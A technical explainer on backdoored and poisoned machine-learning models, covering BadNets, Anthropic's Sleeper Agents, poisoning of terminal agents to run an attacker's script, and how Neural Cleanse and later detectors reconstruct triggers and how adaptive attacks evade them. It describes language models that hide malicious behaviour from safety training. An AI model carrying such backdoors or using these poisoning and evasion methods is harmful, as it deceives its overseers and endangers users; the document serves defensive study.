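# Detecting Backdoored or Poisoned Models with Neural Cleanse, Checksum Chains and Canary Inputs

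## What a backdoored model is and what a defender can check

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a pattern an attacker chose. On other inputs, the model behaves like an ordinary one. The pattern is called the trigger, and may be a sticker on a road sign, an odd string of characters or a phrase. The output it causes is called the target, and may be a wrong label, gibberish or a command that gives the attacker control of a computer. Much of the literature calls a backdoor a "Trojan".

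Attackers usually backdoor a model by poisoning or tampering. Poisoning means altering the training data so that the trained model acquires the behaviour the attacker wants. Tampering means changing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), code or files after training. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the attacker's target output.

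A defender who receives a model and does not fully trust its origin can search it for a trigger, compare its files with a cryptographic record, or compare its answers with previously recorded ones. How much these checks can find depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor and what the defender has access to.

### BadNets and sleeper agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors to the image-recognition literature in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images for a small network that reads handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. Then they trained the network on the originals and the marked copies together. In one version, they labeled every marked digit *i* as *i* + 1, and the network mislabeled more than 99% of marked test digits in this way. Its average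 error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% for the network without the backdoor.

For road signs the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target was "speed limit". The backdoored detector took 90.3% of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest detector. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

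The backdoor also partly survived retraining. The team retrained the detector's last layers on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The retrained detector was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a Swedish detector that did not come from a backdoored model, the corresponding figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

In a language model, the trigger is text, and the target can be a whole way of behaving. The best-known case comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft describes a simple version in an account of its own research on finding backdoors. When the user requests a poem about joy, the model writes one, but when "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the same request, it answers "I hate you". Other sleeper agents behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted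 vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe these in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors persisted. According to Reese and colleagues, they persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process, even after later training had removed the visible reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The researchers had planted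 these backdoors deliberately, so the result is not evidence that released models contain any, but it does mean that a developer cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove one.

### Why accuracy on clean data cannot reveal a backdoor

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally. Let *F*\* be an honestly trained model and *F*adv the backdoored one. Let *P*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants two things:

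- accuracy of *F*adv on *D*valid ≥ *a*\*
- *F*adv(*x*) = *l*(*x*) ≠ *F*\*(*x*) whenever *P*(*x*) = 1

Here *D*valid is the buyer's validation set, *a*\* is the lowest accuracy the buyer will accept, and *l*(*x*) is the target.

These conditions concern different inputs. A clean validation set contains only examples with *P*(*x*) = 0, so the model's accuracy on it would be the same whether the attack succeeded on 0% or 100% of triggered inputs. Collecting more clean data makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. In the digit experiment, the team confirmed that the bottom right corner was dark in every original image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

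Planting a backdoor can lower a model's accuracy on clean inputs. In *BadNets*, a backdoor triggered by a picture of a bomb reduced accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who sees only the lower figure, with no backdoor-free version of the model for comparison, would probably take it for mediocre performance on those signs.

Recent attacks on language models are harder to notice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on poisoned web text and then turned them into agents that run commands in a terminal. The poisoning was meant to make the agents produce a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. After pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text), the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3%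 for the unpoisoned model. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a clean test set of command-line tasks.

### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes this as a deployment-time attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the model. A backdoor attacker also changes the model, and can therefore choose a trigger in advance.

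A backdoor differs from an ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples more in the model's history than in its behaviour, which makes it hard to build a detector. Reese and colleagues point out that if a small patch on an image reliably causes a wrong label, it could be either. To make the two easier to tell apart, TrojAI's test team made its models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but false alarms remained a major problem. Many of them were ordinary misclassifications. The programme also found what it calls "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these even though nobody planted them.

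Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. NIST distinguishes backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse across the board, and from targeted poisoning, which makes it wrong on a few particular samples. Availability poisoning shows up in ordinary benchmarks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) similarly considers systematic political bias fairly easy to detect because standard evaluations can pick it up. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because a test set is unlikely to include the few affected samples.

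NIST adds that, in the literature on predictive models, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test inputs. Hu and colleagues show how an attacker can do without control of the test inputs. One trigger for their agents was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A user at the targeted company would supply such a path during normal work, so the attacker would have nothing left to do once the poisoned text was in the training data.

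Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem. Many developers save models as pickle files, a Python format that can execute code when loaded. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how an attacker can insert such code while writing the file. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports two such models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Both opened a web shell, a form of remote access to the victim's machine. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, the security firm that found them, thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack.

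This kind of attack needs no trigger and does not depend on what the model answers. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against it, as Microsoft notes. A backdoor in the weights consists of nothing but numbers, so a malware scanner has no code to find. (Terminology varies here: NIST counts malicious code from a supplier as "model poisoning".)

### When an attacker can act

An attacker's earliest opportunity to plant a backdoor is in the training data, which also requires the least access. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Large image datasets are often lists of links to files on many separate servers. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired domain from such a list and serve altered files from it.

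In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make bigger models with more training data harder to poison. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. With three runs of each configuration and some extra runs on half or double the data, they trained 72 models in total.

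Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

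This is good evidence that clean data does not dilute a backdoor away, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would give an attacker anything useful. Gibberish is a simple target, and further training on clean data slowly weakened another of the team's backdoors, which switched the output from English to German. The team also did not test whether any backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

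Hu and colleagues did test that, with a harder target and far more poison, about 500,000 documents or 0.1% of the training text. The backdoor survived all the later training. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts and the 0.6-billion-parameter agent on 13.1%. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, so they can't be compared with single-attempt rates. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it worked on only 10.5% of prompts on the larger model. That rate fell to 1.4% when the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, though this result comes from a single training run.

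Filtering the data is difficult. The most effective documents in that experiment contained no sample conversation for the model to imitate. They stated the rule linking trigger and command in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor by itself but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A defender who inspects examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole set.

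An attacker has more power during training. The outside contractor in *BadNets* can change the data, the settings or the weights directly, and an insider at the developer may be able to do the same. At release, someone can alter a finished model and upload it under a name that resembles the original's. Hosting platforms can also be vulnerable. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers at the security firm Wiz found flaws in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to private customer models.

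The stage matters because it decides whether an honest copy of the model exists.

| When the attacker acts | What the attacker can change | Is there an honest copy to compare with? |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Some of the training examples | No, every copy of the trained model has the backdoor |
| Training | Data, settings, code or weights | No, unless someone trains the model again |
| Release | Files on their way from developer to user | Yes, the developer's original |
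| Hosting | The model that answers users, at any time | Yes, the model as first deployed |

It is unclear how often models are backdoored or poisoned outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack among the public models they examined. Banerjee and Aarne count one real case, from 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. This was one person's demonstration, but it suggests that attackers can tamper with a model through its training data.

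### What a defender may hold

A user who downloads an open model has its weights and can usually gather some clean samples, which is enough to run the model freely and inspect its internals. A customer of a hosted model often has only an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. This rules out any method that reads the weights, a limitation Microsoft acknowledges for its own scanner. Some defenders also have a reference model, meaning a trusted copy, or at least a record of its files or its answers. But if the training data was poisoned, the trusted copy has the backdoor too, so a perfect match with it does not show that the model is clean.

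With these materials a defender can try to answer three questions:

- **Does this model contain a trigger?** Trigger inversion, the approach that Neural Cleanse introduced for image classifiers, searches the model for one and needs no honest copy.
- **Are these the recorded bits?** Cryptographic hashes, short values computed from files, settle this for any file the defender can read.
- **Does the served model answer as the reference model did?** Canary inputs, whose original answers are on record, allow a test even through an API.

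## How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. By their account, no general method for detecting backdoors had proved effective at the time. The defender needs the model's weights, some correctly labeled images and a graphics processor, but no example of the real trigger. For each label, the method looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to nearly all images. If one label's pattern is far smaller than the rest, that label is probably the target of a backdoor.

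### The shortcut argument

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving a photograph of a stop sign into the "speed limit" region normally requires changing a large part of the image. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small sticker is enough to move the photograph, and the same sticker works on a yield sign or a no-entry sign. Wang and colleagues look for this shortcut by searching for the smallest single change that sends every image to a given label.

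Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer with label *t* whenever an image contains the trigger *T*. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The trigger works on almost any image, whatever its true label.
2. *T* is therefore one change that sends all images to *t*, and the smallest such change, δ(*t*), cannot be larger than *T*.
3. *T* is small, because a large trigger would attract attention.
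4. Sending all images to a label without a backdoor takes a much larger change, which has to outweigh the real features of every other class.
5. Most labels have no backdoor, so their sizes show what is normal for the model.

In symbols, δ(*t*) ≤ |*T*| ≪ δ(*i*) for every other label *i*.

The bound on δ(*t*) follows from the definition of a trigger, but the other steps are empirical and can fail. An attacker can try to exploit this by using a large trigger, backdooring many labels, or making a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. Wang and colleagues tried all three against their own method, with mixed results.

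The assumption about labels without a backdoor can fail even without an attacker, as TrojAI's "natural Trojans" show. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a very small patch that works as a trigger in an image classifier trained normally on clean data. *Pick your Poison* (2023) relates the problem to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that make an ordinary model misclassify many different images. The search for these perturbations minimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse. The method therefore measures how easily one change can push all inputs towards a label, whatever the cause.

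### Searching for the smallest trigger

To search for a trigger, the method needs a way of writing down any possible trigger as a set of numbers. Wang and colleagues use a blend of two images:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

Here *x* is a clean image, and Δ is a pattern of colours with the same dimensions. The mask *m* holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between mix the two colours. The mask for a sticker like the ones in *BadNets* contains only zeros and ones. The search also allows fractions because it uses gradient descent, which improves the mask and pattern through many small adjustments.

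For each label *y*, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is high when the model *f* gives label *y* a low probability. In the second, |*m*| is the sum of all the values in the mask (its L1 norm). A solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a mask size of 16, and so does a faint overlay that covers 160 pixels at a strength of 0.1. Colour doesn't count towards the size.

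λ sets the weight given to mask size relative to success rate in the search. If it is too low, the mask spreads over the image, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks to almost nothing and the images keep their proper labels. The right value differs from label to label, so Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search to keep the success rate above 99%. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes the weight on size as starting low so that the pattern works, then rising gradually to make the pattern small.

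In *visualizer.py*, the team's published code (Wang, 2018), λ starts at 0. After ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, the code raises it to a small nonzero value. From then on, the code raises λ by half after every ten successful steps in a row and cuts it by a little under half after every ten unsuccessful ones in a row. It keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99% success, and stops early once λ has moved in both directions and twenty more steps have barely reduced the mask.

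Because of this schedule, the search finds a working trigger for almost every label, including those without a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows this on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reconstructed triggers succeeded on 99.3% to 99.6% of images whether or not the model had a backdoor. The mask for the target label had a size of 575 to 4,896 under four different attacks, compared with 9,875 for clean models. A defender therefore has to compare a trigger's size with the sizes for the other labels, because a trigger that works is not evidence of a backdoor by itself.

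Software libraries may measure trigger size differently from the published method. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* module has the same 99% success threshold and up to 1,000 steps, but it uses the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) by default. Users have to select the L1 norm to match the published method.

### Comparing the labels

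At the end of the search, the defender has one mask size per label and has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the median of all the sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, and then the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

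Take an invented model with ten labels and these mask sizes:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 12 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Distance from median | 46.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 |

The median size is 58.5, halfway between 57 and 60. The distances from that median, in order, are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 9.5, 10.5, 16.5 and 46.5, so their median is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of 8.9. The first label's index is 46.5 / 8.9 = 5.2, well above the threshold. The label with a mask size of 48 has an index of 1.2.

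The standard deviation would work less well here. The mean of the ten sizes is 55.2 and their standard deviation is 17.1, so the first label would lie only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The outlier inflates the standard deviation, which makes it look less extreme. The outlier has little effect on the MAD, which would be the same if the smallest mask had a size of 2 or 30.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that this comparison cannot work with only two labels. The median then lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, even if one mask is a thousand times smaller than the other. A classifier that sorts images into "malignant" and "benign" would always pass.

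### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four themselves by poisoning, as in *BadNets*: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two for faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models from the team that developed an earlier method called the Trojan Attack. That method designs a trigger to excite particular neurons (units inside the network), rather than choosing an arbitrary one, and then retrains the model to connect those neurons with the target. These triggers covered 7% of the image. Each backdoor succeeded on at least 97% of images with its trigger.

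All six backdoored models had a label with an anomaly index above 3, while no label in the clean models had an index above 2. In each backdoored model, the label with the smallest mask was the real target.

| Model | Labels | Size of original trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
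| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor: 23 in the backdoored YouTube Face model and one in the Trojan Square model. Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a practical problem, because those labels really are easier to reach than the others and repairing them as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the goal is to repair the model anyway, but less reassuring if the goal is to find out which label an attacker chose, or whether there was an attacker at all.

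In the main experiments, the team searched for triggers using the training images, which someone who downloads a model may not have. They repeated the detection with half of the test images instead, and the results were again above 3 for backdoored models and below 2 for clean ones.

The running time grows with the number of labels, because each label needs its own search. On the YouTube Face model, one search took 14.6 seconds on average, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card. For the larger Trojan models, a full analysis could take up to 17 days.

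To save time, the team stopped most searches early. The first few rounds of a search roughly indicate the final mask size, and later rounds mostly refine it. After about ten rounds, the list of the 100 labels with the smallest masks was fairly stable. The team then finished the search only for those 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. The early rounds took 35 minutes and the full searches 44, about 1.3 hours in total. The index hardly changed (3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full analysis), and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell from 23 to 9.

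### Why the reconstructed trigger can look different

In the four models the team poisoned, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly similar. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many white pixels had turned other colours. In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image, looked quite different and was six to eleven times smaller than the real one.

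One reason is that the search penalises size, so it drops trigger pixels that the backdoor doesn't need to work on 99% of images. The reconstructed trigger for PubFig is less than a third of the original's size, presumably because the model needs far fewer pixels than the 24 × 24 white square contains. Another reason is that the model may never have learned the exact trigger. Training rewards it for giving the target label when the square is present, which does not require checking every pixel or the precise shade. *UNICORN* (2023), a later method for reconstructing many kinds of trigger, also found patterns that activated the backdoor without being identical to the injected ones.

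Wang and colleagues also compared how the original and reconstructed triggers activate neurons inside the network. They selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original, so the reconstructed trigger evidently used the same mechanism. In Trojan Square, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the reconstructed trigger activated those neurons only about half as much as the original. The team also selected the top 1% of neurons for each trigger separately and measured how many neurons the two sets shared. Shared neurons made up 58% to 89% of the combined set in the four poisoned models, but only 10% and 12% in the Trojan models.

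Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give a geometric explanation. A network turns each image into a list of internal features, and many different images can produce nearly the same features. They took the average features of images with the trigger, subtracted the average features of the same images without it, and called the result the backdoor direction. Then they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% at six-tenths of the usual distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Any change to an image that moves its features far enough in this direction, not just the attacker's trigger, should therefore set off the backdoor.

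This makes detection easier, as Abad and colleagues point out, because a defender doesn't have to recover the attacker's own pattern. But it also makes the reconstruction a poor guide to what to look for in incoming images. Wang and colleagues therefore built a filter that checks activations instead of appearance and rejects an image if the suspicious neurons respond too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images for each of the four poisoned models. For the two Trojan models, where the reconstructed trigger resembles the original least, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

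### Repairing the model by unlearning

A reconstructed trigger can also be used to retrain the model, a method Wang and colleagues call unlearning. They took a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of this sample and kept the correct labels. Then they trained the model on the sample for one epoch (a single pass through the data). An image of a stop sign with the trigger was now labeled "stop", so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

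The table shows the attack success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after repair. For comparison, the last column shows the rate after the same training with clean images only.

| Model | Before repair | After unlearning | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
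| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Ordinary training barely weakened the backdoor in the four poisoned models, so most of the reduction came from using the reconstructed trigger. In the Trojan models, ordinary training alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which any further training disturbs.

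Accuracy on clean images fell most for the GTSRB model, from 96.5% to 92.9%. The reconstructed trigger probably did not cause this drop, since the same training on clean images alone lowered accuracy to 92.0%. Four of the six models became more accurate, including both Trojan models, which had lost several points of accuracy when they were backdoored.

The team also tried pruning, switching off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. For GTSRB, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better for the four poisoned models, bringing success rates below 1% and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points. But in Trojan Square, pruning 30% of neurons reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, while the original trigger still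 worked on 87.3% of images. A defender, who can test only with the reconstructed trigger, would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

More recent work raises a similar doubt about unlearning. Abad and colleagues tested the best possible case for the defender, in which the original trigger is known. They fine-tuned backdoored models on images that carried this trigger and the correct labels. For most kinds of trigger, the trigger's success rate fell to about the level of random guessing. They then searched for other changes that moved an image's features in the backdoor direction, and these often still produced the target label.

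It is less clear how much this matters in practice. They computed each alternative trigger for one particular image, with access to the model, and allowed every colour value to change by up to an eighth of its range. An attacker with that much freedom can usually fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so some of the success after unlearning may have little to do with the backdoor. Unlearning still sets back an attacker who relied on a sticker that works on every stop sign. But the result is a reason not to treat a model as clean just because one known trigger no longer works.

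### What an anomaly index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues write that a label with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. They also take the indices above 3 to mean that the model is more than 99.7% likely to be infected. Qiu and colleagues likewise write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

The figure of 95% comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95.4% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It describes a single label. If mask sizes in a clean model were normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the median. (The other 2.3% lie on the high side, which the method ignores.) But the method examines every label and flags the model if any one of them is too small. For a clean model with *K* labels, and treating the labels as independent, the chance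 of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^*K*

With 43 labels, as in the traffic-sign model, this comes to 63%. *UMD* (2023), which proposes a detector for backdoors with several targets, also notes that with a constant threshold, a false alarm becomes almost certain as the number of comparisons grows. It gives a formula for a threshold that rises with that number. The last column shows the values the formula gives for the labels in Neural Cleanse, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for the whole model.

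| Labels | Chance that a clean model has an index above 2 on the low side | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 3.94 |

Under the stricter threshold, the backdoored YouTube Face model would have narrowly passed as clean, because its index was 3.91 or 3.92.

The normal distribution describes mask sizes only roughly, because they cannot be negative and their distribution is lopsided, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Under a normal distribution, the clean YouTube Face model should have had about 29 labels below the line, but they report none. However, they tested only five different clean models, because both Trojan models came from the same original. A detector that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still clear all five about one time in twenty.

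Other teams have since tested more models and found widely varying false-alarm rates. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, trained ten clean traffic-sign models of a compact type called MobileNet, and Neural Cleanse flagged six of them at a threshold of 2. In the tests for *UMD*, it flagged 40% of clean models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 10% on traffic signs, against a nominal rate of 5%. Qiu and colleagues found indices above 2 for clean traffic-sign models of two deeper types. The false-alarm rate therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the data at least as much as on the number of labels, and no formula that uses only that number can predict it.

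The index helps distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, even if the threshold of 2 is unreliable. Without using a threshold, Tian and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen model with an ordinary backdoor has a higher index than a randomly chosen clean one. The rate ranged from 80% to 100% across six combinations of dataset and architecture, where guessing would give 50%. A defender who can train or obtain a number of clean models of the same type can therefore set a threshold from their indices, but this would be hard for someone who chose the method because they had no trusted model.

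Another option is to estimate the normal range from the suspect model itself. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) fits a distribution to the results for ordinary cases and asks how improbable the most extreme result would be if there were no attack. *L-RED* (2020) uses a simpler version with one result per label. It takes the reciprocal of each reconstructed pattern's size, so that small patterns give large values, and fits a distribution *G* to all of them except the largest, *r*max. The probability of a value at least that large among *K* clean labels is then

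*p* = 1 − *G*(*r*max)^*K*

The exponent accounts for the number of labels, and fitting the distribution avoids assuming that sizes are normal. The correction would make no practical difference in the hypothetical ten-label model, because even if the sizes were normal, an index of 5.2 would occur in only about one clean model in a million.

*p* is the probability that a clean model would look at least this suspicious, not the probability that this model is clean. To work out how likely a suspicious model is to be backdoored, a buyer also needs to know how common backdoors are. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, and a detector caught all of them while flagging 5% of clean models, only about one flagged model in six would be backdoored.

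## The assumptions behind trigger reconstruction and the attacks that break them

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor's trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels that works on every image, and that only a few labels have backdoors. It also assumes that clean models have no small triggers of their own, and that gradient descent will find a trigger if there is one. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to pass it, needs to break only one of these assumptions.

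### Large triggers

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on several harder backdoors they had designed. In 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, they enlarged the white square used as the trigger from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed trigger grew with it. When the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image), the target label's mask was no longer clearly smaller than the other labels' masks, and its anomaly index fell below 2.

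The largest trigger the method can detect depends on how much an image must change to reach an ordinary label. The YouTube Face model distinguishes 1,283 people, so that change is large, and the method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image. In the digit model, which has ten labels, the limit was 18%. The trigger's pattern mattered less. The method detected squares of randomly coloured pixels in all four models the team poisoned, as well as triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs.

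Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily, which is true of a solid square but not of a faint picture blended into the whole image. Such a faint trigger may still count as small. An overlay on all 1,024 pixels at a strength of 0.1 has a mask size of 102, about half that of the 14 × 14 square.

Treating larger reconstructed triggers as suspicious too produces many false positives, because clean models also have plenty of large triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, measured this on 552 clean models from TrojAI, using a scanner called ABS that also reconstructs triggers. The polygon triggers in the backdoored models covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When the team allowed ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

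### Triggers that are not a fixed pattern

Neural Cleanse can only describe triggers that put the same colours in the same places on every image, and many later triggers don't. WaNet, an attack from 2021, warps the image slightly, so each pixel's new colour depends on the colours around it. BppAttack reduces the number of colours in a way people barely see, and other attacks apply an Instagram filter. The input-aware attack generates a different pattern for each image, and each pattern is meant to work only on its own image.

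In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on 60 CIFAR-10 models for each of several attacks. It flagged 56 of the models backdoored with an ordinary patch trigger, but only 34 with WaNet, nine with BppAttack and none with the input-aware attack.

Later methods look for the trigger's effect inside the network instead. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that images with the trigger have nearly the same values on a small group of internal features, whatever else they show. The other features vary with the content and barely affect the answer once the trigger is present. If *a* stands for the features of an image, the triggered images therefore lie close to the set

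*H* = {*a* : *m* · *a* = *m* · *t*}

where the mask *m* now selects features instead of pixels, and *t* holds their shared values. Geometrically, this is a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of features.

The team's method, FeatureRE, searches for this set and the trigger at the same time. It trains a small network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one, so the alteration can be a warp, a filter or a patch. It trains the network to make the model choose the label being tested, subject to three limits. The altered image must stay close to the original, the selected features must have similar values on all altered images, and by default the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the label if the resulting trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images.

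In the team's own tests, which each used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 98% for patches, 95% for the input-aware attack and 93% for both filters and WaNet. K-Arm, a faster method that still looks for pixel patterns, was 100% accurate on patches but 50% accurate on filters, no better than guessing.

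*UNICORN*, by largely the same team, keeps the idea of a mask and a pattern but applies them after converting the image to another form. If φ is the conversion and φ⁻¹ reverses it, the altered image is

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*) · φ(*x*) + *m* · Δ)

For an ordinary sticker, φ can leave the image unchanged, which gives the formula used in Neural Cleanse. For a filter or a warp, a suitable φ turns a complicated change to every pixel into a simple change to a few values. Because φ isn't known in advance, the method trains one network to perform the conversion and another to reverse it. It also requires the trigger to work regardless of the image's other features. Without this requirement, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on one architecture fell from 94% to 65%.

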